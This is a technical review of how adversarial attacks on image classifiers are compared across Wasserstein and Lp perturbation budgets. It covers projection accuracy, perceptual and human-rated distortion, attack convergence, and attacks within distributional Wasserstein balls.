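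Shirian and colleagues checked a milder case with repeated runs on 700 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. After one run, L1-APGD succeeded on 88.7% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Keeping the highest-loss result from five runs raised these rates to 92.4% and 94.4%, halving the gap. After the five runs, both versions had succeeded on 643 images, only the capped version on another 18, and only the uncapped version on another 4. Capped perturbations also lie in the uncapped set, so all 665 images count as failures there, and the true ASR for that set is at least 95.0%.

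In the matched reruns, the uncapped L1-APGD also failed on 3% of ImageNet images for which a successful perturbation of exactly the allowed size was already known.

### Two limits on heartbeat recordings

The same thing happens when one of the two limits is a Wasserstein distance. Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, attacked classifiers of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity as a single line over time. In one dimension the Wasserstein distance between series u and v needs no optimisation:

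W(u, v) = Σᵢ |Σⱼ≤ᵢ (uⱼ − vⱼ)|.

The inner sum is the amount that has to cross from step i to step i + 1, and adding these amounts over all i gives the total transport.

After each gradient step, their attack clips the series to an L-infinity ball, then reduces the Wasserstein distance by gradient descent until the series is inside the Wasserstein ball. They point out that this procedure may not find the nearest allowed point.

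Wang and colleagues found that as either radius grew with the other held fixed, the attack success rate first rose and then, on two of the three datasets they discuss, fell. They attribute the fall to a search space too large for the projection to handle. This must be roughly right, because enlarging either ball only adds allowed perturbations. The clipping step is further evidence, since attacks that used it generally succeeded more often than attacks that projected directly onto the Wasserstein ball, even though clipping rules out some perturbations.

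Wang and colleagues also compared their attack with ordinary L-infinity PGD. They recognised that equal radii would be unfair, so they set PGD's radius to the largest L-infinity perturbation among their Wasserstein examples. A Wasserstein radius of 0.01, for instance, gave an L-infinity radius of 0.2. The Wasserstein attack had the higher ASR in most settings, and they concluded that it is stronger at the same scale.

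The matching rule excludes that conclusion because it makes the L-infinity ball large enough to contain every Wasserstein example. Where PGD did worse, its search missed successful adversarial examples inside the ball. The rule also allows a single extreme example to set the radius for the whole test set.

The units of the published radii are also doubtful. Each change uᵢ − vᵢ is the difference between two neighbouring running totals in the formula, so it can't exceed W. A distance of 0.01 can't allow a change of 0.2, so the radii must be on some other scale, perhaps because the distances were divided by a total.

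### Shifts, rotations and blurs

If no norm is obviously the right one for measuring realised size, a familiar image change might serve as a yardstick. Hu and colleagues measured shifts, rotations and Gaussian blurs in both L2 and Wasserstein distance, and tested an ordinary network on them. These are some of their CIFAR-10 averages:

| Change | L2 | Wasserstein | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
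|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 94.8% |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 41.0 | 1.0 | 94.5% |
| Shift by 20% | 82.6 | 3.7 | 93.6% |
| Rotation by 5° | 38.4 | 0.8 | 91.6% |
| Rotation by 20° | 71.4 | 2.8 | 64.1% |
| Blur 3 pixels wide | 14.8 | 0.8 | 35.1% |
| Blur 7 pixels wide | 31.3 | 2.2 | 15.4% |

They warn that the raw values of the two distances are not comparable. The L2 column also includes distances above 55.4, the maximum between two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, so it isn't on the usual scale. They may have measured it after standardising the pixel values.

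Ratios within a column are still usable. Shifting four times as far multiplies the Wasserstein distance by 3.7 but the L2 distance by only 2. This supports the claim that Wasserstein distance reflects how far something moves, while L2 distance begins to saturate once the edges no longer overlap.

The table shows, though, that a change's size in one norm doesn't determine its size in the other. The 5° rotation and the narrow blur have the same Wasserstein size, but the rotation is 2.6 times as large in L2. Neither distance predicts how much accuracy the network loses. The narrow blur is the smallest or joint smallest change in both columns and lowers accuracy by 60 points, while the longest shift is the largest in both and lowers it by about one point.

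Which change the attacker chooses matters even more. A 5% shift has a Wasserstein size of 1.0 and barely harms the ordinary network. But at a radius just below 1.0, Hu and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained to resist Wasserstein attacks to 0%.

### Learned measures of similarity

Many researchers now report a perceptual measure alongside the norm. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the activations, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to the original. LPIPS equals 0 for identical images.

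By these measures, distortion can differ greatly between images perturbed within the same radius. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average LPIPS of 0.09 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. The standard deviations are large, at 0.07 for the smallest radius.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares the LPIPS of its attack with that of harmless edits. The attack, at a radius of 8/255, had an average LPIPS of 0.067. Saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG scored 0.006, and cropping two pixels and resizing scored 0.074. This comparison is easier to interpret than a radius alone, but equal LPIPS doesn't mean that two changes look alike, because resizing displaces edges and an attack adds noise.

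A good score also does not always reflect the choice of norm. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) reports several measures for AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, on one CIFAR-10 network. One of them, PSNR, is the root-mean-square change on a logarithmic scale, so we can convert it to an approximate L2 length.

| AutoAttack version | PSNR | L2 length implied by PSNR | LPIPS | "WD" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
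| L1 | 28.8 | 2.0 | 0.0096 | 0.17 |
| L2 | 40.9 | 0.5 | 0.0010 | 0.06 |
| L-infinity | 31.0 | 1.6 | 0.0085 | 0.58 |

The L2 attack looks far gentler than the others, but its perturbation was only a quarter to a third as long. The attack's radius was evidently 0.5, and a longer L2 perturbation would have scored worse. The L1 and L-infinity perturbations have similar lengths and LPIPS scores, but the L-infinity value is 3.5 times the L1 value on the last measure, presumably Wasserstein distance.

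The conversion also means that PSNR and L2 aren't independent evidence. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of medical-imaging models, reports L2, PSNR and SSIM alongside the attack success rate, but for images of the same size, L2 and PSNR contain the same information.

A more basic worry is that an attack on an image classifier might also distort LPIPS scores, since LPIPS is built from image classifiers. TransferLab, a research group at the German institute appliedAI, tested this on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The group attacked a VGG network with L-infinity PGD, which reached a misclassification rate of 98.94%, and chose radii for two Wasserstein attacks that gave a similar rate. With damage matched in this way, the attacks could be compared on LPIPS.

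The control was a set of "fake adversaries", each made by adding a perturbation crafted for one image to a different image. In the PGD test, the network misclassified only 7% of these. The reasoning was that if LPIPS responded only to visible distortion, real and fake adversaries should score about the same.

With LPIPS built on VGG-16, the PGD adversaries scored higher than the fakes, and the gap between the two distributions was 0.181. With LPIPS built on AlexNet instead, the gap shrank to 0.005. The Wasserstein attacks, however, shifted the scores with both AlexNet and a third network. The group concluded that LPIPS can't compare Wasserstein attacks with others and that human surveys are still needed.

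The PGD result is convincing and means that LPIPS should at least not use the network that the attack targets. The control is weaker for Wasserstein attacks. Their perturbations move brightness that is already in the image, so they depend on its edges. The same pattern no longer follows the edges when it is added to a different picture, and it may look quite different there. Real and fake adversaries could then score differently because they actually look different. The group's examples fit this reading, since Wasserstein adversaries with low LPIPS were almost indistinguishable from the originals and those with high LPIPS had very noticeable changes.

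The problem is smaller for comparisons within one family of attacks. When Shirian and colleagues capped L1-APGD at 4/255 on a ResNet-50, median LPIPS fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049, and a second learned measure, DISTS, fell by 62%. Both versions of the attack use the same objective and network, so any bias should affect them similarly. Shirian and colleagues claim only that measured distortion is lower, and make no claim about what people see. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) addresses the general problem by reporting nine quality measures, on the grounds that single measures disagree and that attackers can optimise against them.

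### Asking people

Attacks with the same radius aren't always equally visible to people. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested four attacks on models that interpret both images and text, all with an L-infinity radius of 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the other two.

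These percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how visible each one is. Participants were told that half the images were perturbed, when all were, and they had to choose 20 out of 40, which fixes the average at 50%. If AnyAttack had been less conspicuous, the other three would have scored higher without any change to their images.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) avoids this by showing people one image at a time and asking whether it is original or modified. Eight people judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original. For adversarial images, the share ranged from 11.5% for the P2FA attack to 57.0% for DiffAttack. The paper acknowledges that results from eight people are only a rough indication, but the range is wide.

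*SCOOTER* (2025) compared automatic measures with human ratings of unrestricted attacks, which have no norm ball. Of 15 measures that compare an image with its original, TOPIQ agreed best with the ratings, but its rank correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three of the attacks. Attack success didn't correlate with how well the changes escaped notice. The low correlations may not carry over to small perturbations inside a norm ball, but they are a reason to be wary of matching attacks by any single score.

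None of these studies showed the same viewers both a Wasserstein attack and an L-infinity attack. The survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) would suit this comparison. Its 330 participants judged whether images were perturbed, viewing clean images and versions at L-infinity radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. Adding versions at several Wasserstein radii would identify pairs of Wasserstein and L-infinity radii at which people detect perturbations equally often, though only for the attacks used.

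## How attack quality distorts comparisons with Wasserstein attacks

A weak optimiser can distort the comparison whatever rule sets the radii, and for Wasserstein attacks the error can be very large. On one CIFAR-10 network, three versions of the Wasserstein attack at a radius of 0.005 have attack success rates (ASRs) of 10%, 31% and 96%. An L-infinity attack with an ASR of 60% would look stronger than the first two and weaker than the third, although neither ball changes between these comparisons.

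### Projecting with a smoothed plan

To project a proposed image w onto a Wasserstein ball around the original image x, PGD has to find the image z closest to w that some transport plan can produce from x with a transport cost of at most ε. A plan has one entry for every pair of pixels, so it needs about a million entries for a CIFAR-10 channel and about 2.5 billion for a 224 × 224 channel.

Wong and colleagues made the problem manageable in two ways. They let intensity move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel, which leaves 25 entries per pixel. They also added an entropy term to the quantity being minimised,

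½‖w − z‖₂² + γ Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ,

where Π is the transport plan and γ sets the amount of smoothing. The extra term allows a fast solution by repeated rescaling, adapted from the Sinkhorn iteration, a standard way to approximate transport distances. Each round rescales the rows of the plan to match the original image, rescales its columns to match the new one, and adjusts a price on transport to keep the total cost within ε. This is projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10 it usually needed 30 to 40 rounds per projection.

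At a radius of 0.1, the attack reduced a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of the provably L-infinity-robust network discussed earlier fell only from 66% to 61%. Wong and colleagues concluded that the network's robustness transferred remarkably well.

Their test procedure increases the number of attack steps along with the radius. The attack on each CIFAR-10 image started at a radius of 0.001 and multiplied it by 1.17 at regular intervals until it succeeded or had taken 400 steps. The stated maximum radius of 0.53 implies an increase every ten steps. The attack therefore took ten steps at a radius of 0.001, but had taken about 300 by the time the radius passed 0.1. Some of the fall in accuracy along their curves may come from the extra steps.

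### A ball smaller than its label

The entropy term is lowest when a plan spreads intensity evenly, which wastes the transport budget. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have an intensity of 1. A smoothed plan might send 0.2 from each to the other, which uses 0.4 of the budget without changing the image. A plan can therefore use up its budget while producing an image still close to the original.

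Wong and colleagues pointed out that their approximate projections always stay inside the ball, so the adversarial examples are valid. But these examples can come from a ball much smaller than the stated radius, which distorts comparisons with other attacks.

Wu and colleagues measured how far projected Sinkhorn falls short of an exact projection. They generated two random 400-pixel images at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797, then used the method to project one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. An exact projection would be at a distance of 0.5, but the method returned distances from 0.267 with the most smoothing to 0.437 with the least smoothing that avoided numerical errors. With a radius of 1.0, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

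The attack needs large steps because, after a small step, the projection can pull the image back further than the step moved it, so the search stays near the centre of the ball. Wu and colleagues found that small steps barely reduced accuracy. Large steps made the attack stronger, but also noisier and more prone to numerical overflow.

They then used a linear programming solver to compute the exact distances of adversarial examples for 100 MNIST digits. At a stated radius of 0.5, projected Sinkhorn had moved the digits by an average of 0.110, about a fifth of the allowed distance. The next table lists these distances with the accuracies from the same paper, and includes an attack that projects exactly for comparison.

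| Attack on an ordinary MNIST network | Stated radius | Average exact distance | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 0.5 | 0.110 | 40.1% |
| Exact projection, pixel range ignored | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | 42.6% |
| Exact projection, pixel range ignored | 0.5 | 0.493 | 0.0% |
| Exact projection, pixel range enforced | 0.5 | 0.445 | 0.0% |

The first two rows are the closest to a like-for-like comparison, because neither attack enforced the pixel range in these tests. At a similar realised distance, the two attacks do almost the same damage. Projected Sinkhorn therefore seems to have been weak on MNIST mainly because it searched a ball about a fifth of the stated size. The distances are averages over 100 digits, which can hide differences between images. Wu and colleagues give no such distances for CIFAR-10, so the same may not be true there.

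### Exact projection and Frank–Wolfe

Wu and colleagues' first attack searches over transport plans instead of images. A plan determines its image, since each new pixel value is the sum of the intensity arriving there. As before, a plan's entries must be nonnegative, the entries for each source pixel must sum to its original intensity, and the total transport cost must be at most εS.

Only the cost limit links the pixels to one another. The attack replaces it with a price λ per unit of transport, so that each pixel can divide up its own intensity separately. If G is the plan after a gradient step and C holds the transport distances, the projection is the plan that minimises

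‖Π − G + λC‖²

subject to the other two rules. At a high price nothing moves, and at a low price the plan costs too much. The attack finds the right price by bisection, halving the range of possible values about 15 times. Wu and colleagues call this dual projection, and it is exact up to a small tolerance.

Their second attack applies the Frank–Wolfe method, which Duhme and colleagues used for Lp balls, to transport plans. Each step moves part of the way towards the allowed plan that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear. A weighted average of two allowed plans is also allowed, so the attack needs no projection.

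This attack still needs a little smoothing, because the Lagrange multiplier on the transport budget may not determine the plan by itself. Suppose one pixel holds an intensity of 1, the budget is 0.5, and moving each unit of intensity to the next pixel uses 1 of the budget. The best plan moves half the intensity. At the multiplier that makes this plan optimal, moving all of the intensity is as good as moving none, so a rounding error could make the attack move all of it, which would use twice the budget. Adding a small entropy term removes the tie.

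The accuracies below are for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original smoothing | 93.0% | 89.5% | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, least smoothing that ran | 89.9% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| Frank–Wolfe | 33.5% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Exact dual projection | 30.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

Clean accuracy was 94.8%, so the last column corresponds to ASRs of 10%, 31%, 96% and 96%. The final attack reduces accuracy to about the level Wong and colleagues reported at a radius of 0.1, but its radius is one twentieth as large (or about one seventh, if they counted the colour channels separately).

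The attacks in the Sinkhorn and dual-projection rows differ in their gradient step as well as their projection. The Sinkhorn attack stepped along the sign of each gradient entry, as Wong and colleagues had done, while the dual-projection attack kept the relative sizes of the entries. The gap at 0.005 therefore reflects both a better projection and a different step.

A weak attack can also make a defence look far more resistant to Wasserstein changes than it is. Wong and colleagues had trained an MNIST network against projected Sinkhorn. At a radius of 0.5, its accuracy was 86.5% under that attack but 0.6% under dual projection.

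The optimiser even affects what a Wasserstein perturbation looks like. Wong and colleagues observed that their perturbations followed the shapes in the image, and attributed this to the distance. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the optimiser's smoothing, which makes every pixel spread intensity to its neighbours. These exchanges cancel in flat areas but leave a net flow at edges. Wu and colleagues' own attacks made sparse changes that didn't trace the shapes, but the outlines returned when they increased the smoothing in Frank–Wolfe, which is good evidence that the outlines come from the optimiser.

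### Hu and colleagues' corrections

An attack can also exceed its perturbation budget. Because Wong and colleagues define their ball only for normalised images, their attack has to multiply the projected image by the original image's pixel sum, which can push some pixel values above 1. Clamping those values to 1 can take the image out of the ball.

Hu and colleagues found that clamping rarely pushed the original attack's images over the budget, because the attack's weak projection often left more than half the budget unused. When they strengthened the attack but kept the clamping, its images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and in some cases by over 200%.

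Their corrected ball keeps the total intensity fixed. They added the upper limit on pixel values to the projection itself, so the attack no longer needs clamping. They kept the smoothing, but let the projection stop only when the transport cost was within 1% of the allowed radius. With the corrected projection, the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network rose from 0.443 to 0.460.

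Hu and colleagues then replaced the sign of the gradient, which moves every value by the same amount however strongly the loss depends on it, with a step proportional to the gradient. They scaled the new step so that its largest entry matched that of the sign step, which applies the equal-largest-change rule to steps instead of balls. This choice is cautious because the sign step moves every value by the maximum, so it is at least as long in any Lp norm and the new step's advantage can't come from being longer.

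They also made the steps larger, allowing a single value to change by up to 6% of the total intensity. For a grey CIFAR-10 channel, 6% is about 29, while the maximum pixel value is 1. A step this large lands far outside the ball, so the projection largely determines the result. According to Wu and colleagues' analysis, the entropy term distorts the projection less when the starting point is far from the ball, which may be why large steps help.

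Hu and colleagues tested the changes one at a time on the networks that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks. The radii here are converted from their units.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.13 | MNIST, ε = 0.26 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.10 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 91% | 82% | 81% |
| Larger steps | 88% | 69% | 55% | 23% |
| Larger steps, proportional to the gradient | 39% | 8% | 20% | 9% |

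Both changes matter. On the ordinary MNIST network, the full attack reduced the average radius needed from 0.460 to 0.135 without increasing running time.

Later work has not always adopted these corrections. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) tests methods for recovering the original image from an attacked one, using Wong and colleagues' settings with a radius of 0.1 and up to 400 steps. The paper concludes that Wasserstein attacks are harder to undo than the Lp attacks it considers. That may be right, but the experiment used perturbations from one heavily smoothed optimiser, and sparser perturbations from an exact attack could behave differently.

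### The same problem without a difficult projection

Weak optimisation also occurs outside Wasserstein balls. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn images into features for other systems to use. They froze each encoder, trained a final layer to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, and ran PGD in an L2 ball of radius 0.25, where projection only rescales the perturbation.

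One study measured survival, the share of correctly classified images on which, after the attack, the true label still outscores the label that was its closest rival on the clean image. The encoder ViT-B/16 had a survival rate of 60.1% under PGD with 10 steps and 8.4% with 200 steps at the same radius. Its attack success rate (ASR) was therefore at least 39.9% in the first test and at least 91.6% in the second, since an attack can also succeed by making a third label win. For another encoder, DINO ViT-S/16, the extra steps lowered survival by only 2.0 points.

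Repeating the ten-step attack could not make up for its short runs. For every image, Huang and colleagues pooled five runs at each of two step sizes, plus a one-step attack, and kept the perturbation that most reduced the true label's lead. But the smaller step was a tenth of the radius, so ten steps from the centre would reach the surface only if they all went in a straight line.

The survival rate after 10 steps didn't predict the later loss either. The rank correlation between the two was −0.006 across the 42 encoders, 17 of which lost at least 20 points. In an L-infinity ball, ViT-B/16 lost 27.7 points between 10 and 100 steps, so the problem isn't specific to L2. Four adversarially trained encoders lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, so a short attack can also understate the gap between robust and ordinary models.

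These results show that, even with an exact projection, an attack that stops too soon can have less than half the ASR of a longer run in the same ball. Inaccurate projection may therefore not have been the only problem with earlier Wasserstein attacks.

### Checks before comparing two balls

The distances need checking first, on the final images, after any clamping or correction of pixel values. An exact solver is too slow to run at every attack step, but Wu and colleagues found a fivefold shortfall by checking just 100 digits. The average distance, the largest distance and the share of images over budget would together reveal both faults described above. An average well below the radius means that the stated radius describes the attack poorly, though it doesn't prove a fault, since an attack may stop at its first success.

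Convergence needs a separate check for each attack and each model. The simplest check is to keep doubling the number of steps until the ASR hardly changes. In Huang and colleagues' study, going from 200 to 500 steps reduced the survival of ViT-B/16 by only about two more points. A check on one model may not carry over to another, as the contrast between ViT-B/16 and DINO ViT-S/16 shows.

ASR should also keep rising with the radius until it reaches 100%. Hu and colleagues' attack on their own defended CIFAR-10 network left 43% accuracy at a radius of about 0.2 and the same at about 1.6. The larger ball almost certainly contains more adversarial examples, so the search or the 5 × 5 limit on transport was probably limiting the attack. A fall in ASR, like those in the experiments with two simultaneous limits, is a clearer sign of a problem with the attack. When Wu and colleagues used Frank–Wolfe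 to attack the defended MNIST network, accuracy rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Before they corrected the pixel values, accuracy had fallen from 0.8% to 0.0%, so the correction step caused the rise.

Restarts are useful once the runs are long enough. A fair comparison uses the same number of runs for both balls and counts an image as broken if any run breaks it. Step sizes should also vary between runs, because the best step size for one projection can be useless with another.

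Huang and colleagues also propose a warning sign that takes less computation, which they call drift. It is how much further an iterative attack lowers the true label's lead than a one-step attack does, as a proportion of the drop that the gradient predicts. Median drift in the 10-step runs had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of survival. If only 11 encoders could be tested with 200 steps, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of the 17 that lost at least 20 points, while choosing those with the highest survival would find 5. Drift needs only the largest predicted drop within the allowed set, and Frank–Wolfe's linear step computes a quantity of this kind for Wasserstein balls. Huang and colleagues tested drift only for L2 and L-infinity, so its usefulness for Wasserstein attacks is unknown.

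### Equal effort

Wasserstein and L-infinity attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. Wong and colleagues report about 0.02 seconds per round of projected Sinkhorn for 100 CIFAR-10 images, so a projection of 30 to 40 rounds takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds. At that rate, projection alone would take roughly seven to nine hours for 400 steps on all 10,000 test images, while clipping for an L-infinity attack takes negligible time.

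Suppose the gradient for those 100 images takes 0.05 seconds to compute. A Wasserstein step then takes about 15 times as long as an L-infinity step. If both attacks run for 100 steps, the Wasserstein attack uses about 15 times as much computing time, but if both run for the time the Wasserstein attack needs for 100 steps, the L-infinity attack can take about 1,500. It isn't obvious which comparison is fair.

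The ratio also depends on the software and the machine. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' dual projection took 15 rounds, compared with 33 for projected Sinkhorn with its original smoothing, and each round was five to seven times faster. A projection would therefore take about a twelfth of the time, and in the example above, an L-infinity attack given the same time as the Wasserstein attack would get only about 200 steps. On ImageNet, each round of dual projection took about half as long as a round of projected Sinkhorn on one graphics card and slightly longer on another. Counting gradient calculations gives a measure that doesn't depend on hardware, but it leaves out the time spent on projections.

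Limits on computation can also change the attack. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposes an attack that searches over flows of intensity, where projection takes much less computation. In first experiments, its adversarial examples needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large as those of Wong and colleagues' attack. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes a projection for a whole test set that uses an optimal matching between original and altered images. Its experiments instead pair each image with its own altered version, because the matching takes too much computation. The distance calculated from this pairing is never smaller than the true distance and may be larger, so the attack may stop before reaching its limit.

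The best solution is to run both attacks until more effort makes no difference, and to report ASR against both steps and time. Unequal effort then matters little, provided that restarts and other step sizes don't change the result. If only one attack converges, the comparison may still support a conclusion in one direction. If the Wasserstein attack has the higher ASR despite a poor search, a better search would widen its lead, as long as its images are within budget and the L-infinity attack has converged. If its ASR is lower, the cause could be either a less harmful ball or a weaker optimiser, and the experiment can't separate the two.

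## Wasserstein balls around a whole dataset

The pixel Wasserstein attacks discussed so far change one image at a time. Attacks within a distributional Wasserstein ball treat each image as a single point and share one budget across the whole test set. Papers call both kinds Wasserstein attacks, so readers need to know which kind of ball a radius refers to before they can interpret it.

### The order of the distance

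Take a test set of N samples, each with a mass of 1/N, and suppose the attacker changes sample i by δᵢ without changing its label. If the cost of a move is its L-infinity norm, the attack stays inside the distributional ball of order p and radius ε when

( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖δᵢ‖∞^p )^(1/p) ≤ ε.

This condition applies when every sample moves as a whole. The full definition uses the pairing of original and altered samples that requires the least total movement, and the attacker may split a sample's mass between several destinations.

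As p grows, the largest move dominates the average. At p = ∞, the condition becomes maxᵢ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε, which is the ordinary L-infinity attack with the same limit on every image.

If no sample moves farther than ε, the average of the p-th powers of the distances can't exceed ε^p. The per-sample ball therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball of every finite order p with the same radius. A radius of 8/255 has the same units in both balls, whereas a pixel Wasserstein radius and an L-infinity radius have different units. Equal radii still favour the distributional attacker, because an exact attack on the larger ball can't do worse than one on the smaller ball.

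### One hundred samples

With 100 samples and order 2, moving every sample by ε gives a total squared distance of 100ε². Moving 25 samples by 2ε and leaving the other 75 alone gives the same total, since 25 × 4ε² = 100ε². The next table gives the largest share of samples that an attacker can move by each multiple of the radius while leaving the rest alone.

| Order | Share that can move by 2ε | Share that can move by 4ε |
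|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| Infinity | 0% | 0% |

The effect on the attack success rate (ASR) depends on how far each sample is from the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Suppose that distance is 0.5ε for 20 samples, 1.3ε for 50 and 4ε for 30. A per-sample attack succeeds only on the first 20, so its ASR is 20%. The order-2 attacker can divide a total squared distance of 100ε² among the samples. It uses 5ε² on the first 20 and 84.5ε² on the next 50, which gives an ASR of 70%. The remaining 10.5ε² is too little for any of the last 30, each of which needs 16ε².

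The gap can be even wider. If all 100 samples are 1.01ε from the nearest misclassified point, the per-sample attack causes no errors, while the order-2 attack causes 98.

In both examples the attacker starts with the samples that need the smallest perturbations to be misclassified, which fools the most samples within the budget. An exact distributional attack therefore fools the same samples as a per-sample attack at some larger radius t, except that the budget may run out partway through the samples at distance t. In the first example, t is 1.3ε. The Wasserstein order and ε affect the result only through t, which differs from model to model.

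### The largest single move

An attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget on one sample can move it by N^(1/p)·ε. Largest-norm matching would use this distance as the per-sample radius, so the matched radius would depend on the size of the test set. At order 2, the radius is 10ε for 100 images and 100ε for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. If ε is 8/255, the CIFAR-10 radius is 3.1, about three times the pixel range of 1, and the radius exceeds that range for any test set of more than 1,016 images.

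The distributional attack is no stronger on a larger test set of the same kind. Including every image twice multiplies the farthest one image can move by √2 at order 2, but the best ASR stays the same. If the attacker can split a sample's mass, the limit on movement is the pixel range, not N^(1/p)·ε. Moving 1% of a sample's mass uses a hundredth as much of the budget as moving all of it the same distance, so at order 2 that fraction can go ten times as far, and smaller fractions can go farther still.

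### Spending by gradient size

Bai and colleagues designed an attack for these balls in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023). They observed that even researchers who trained models against distributional balls had tested those models with per-sample attacks.

Their attack follows from a first-order approximation. Let gᵢ be the loss gradient for sample i. For an L-infinity cost and order 2, the worst small perturbation of the dataset moves each sample by

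δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ‖gᵢ‖₁/Υ, where Υ = √((1/N) Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖₁²).

Each sample moves in the usual sign direction, but by a distance proportional to the size of its gradient. If 75 samples have zero gradients and 25 have gradients of equal size, the formula moves the 25 by 2ε, as in the example above. For other orders, the ratio ‖gᵢ‖₁/Υ has the exponent 1/(p − 1), and Υ is the corresponding average. At order infinity the exponent is zero and every sample moves by ε, so the iterated attack becomes ordinary PGD. After each step, the attack rescales all the perturbations by the same factor to return to the ball, then clips the pixel values.

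The choice of loss matters more here than in a per-sample attack. Cross-entropy can keep rising after an image is misclassified, so the attack keeps using its perturbation budget on images it has already fooled. Bai and colleagues therefore used ReDLR, a rectified version of the standard DLR loss that is zero for misclassified images. DLR is based on the gap between the true label's score and the highest score among the other labels. The accuracies below are averages over CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to resist attacks.

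| Attack | L-infinity cost, radius 8/255 | L2 cost, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, per sample | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Order 2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Order 2, DLR | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Order 2, ReDLR | 45.46% | 61.69% |

With an L-infinity cost, two of the three distributional attacks left the model more accurate than AutoAttack did. Their ball contains every perturbation that AutoAttack could have used, so they must have missed adversarial examples. A researcher who had tried only the losses used in those two attacks might have concluded that distributional attacks are the milder threat.

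Even the rectified attack can miss the best perturbation in the ball. In another test, Bai and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find small successful perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet images. They set the order-2 radius to the root-mean-square size of these perturbations, 0.000711, so the ball contained a perturbation of the dataset that made the model misclassify all 1,000 images. The rectified attack caused 934 misclassifications. This may be partly because gradient size measures how quickly the loss rises, whereas the images that need the smallest perturbations are those nearest the decision boundary.

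Distributional and per-sample attacks can be roughly matched by how much they reduce an individual network's accuracy. For each of three CIFAR-10 networks, interpolating between the order-2 results gives the distributional radius that leaves the same accuracy as a per-sample attack at 8/255. This radius is about 4/255 for the network listed as Chen2020Adversarial, 5.4/255 for Carmon2019Unlabeled and 6.6/255 for Engstrom2019Robustness. A better distributional attack would need smaller radii, and no single conversion factor fits all three networks.

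The ranking of models can also change with the attack. Under the per-sample attack, Chen2020Adversarial keeps 51.6% accuracy and Engstrom2019Robustness keeps 49.3%, but under the order-2 attack at the same radius they keep 29.7% and 41.9%. Chen2020Adversarial may have many images that a perturbation slightly larger than 8/255 would cause it to misclassify, or the order-2 attack may be worse at finding errors in Engstrom2019Robustness.

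### Searching first and allocating afterwards

Le and colleagues' method first collects a set of candidate adversarial examples for each image, called its support set, and then chooses which candidates to use while keeping the whole dataset within the Wasserstein ball.

Their own search tries the three highest-scoring wrong labels for CIFAR-10, five for CIFAR-100 and ten for ImageNet. For each label, it takes up to 16 steps of size ε/4 in the direction that most raises that label's score relative to the true label's. Once the model makes an error, eight rounds of bisection move the image back towards the boundary, and the search keeps the closest error found. A linear program then allocates the mass of all the samples to maximise the number of errors within the budget. The solution splits at most one sample, so splitting hardly affects the results.

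As with PGD, a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer, so the method counts errors at the allocation stage. Average loss can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model always gives the true label a probability of 0.11 and each of nine other labels slightly less. It is always right, yet its average cross-entropy is 2.2. A second model gives the true label 0.49 and another label 0.51 on 90% of images, and is almost certain of the right answer on the rest. Its average cross-entropy is only about 0.64, although it is wrong on 90% of images. Le and colleagues prove that a loss always ranks models by their error rate in the ball only if, for each label, it takes one value for right answers and a higher value for wrong answers, and the difference is the same for every label.

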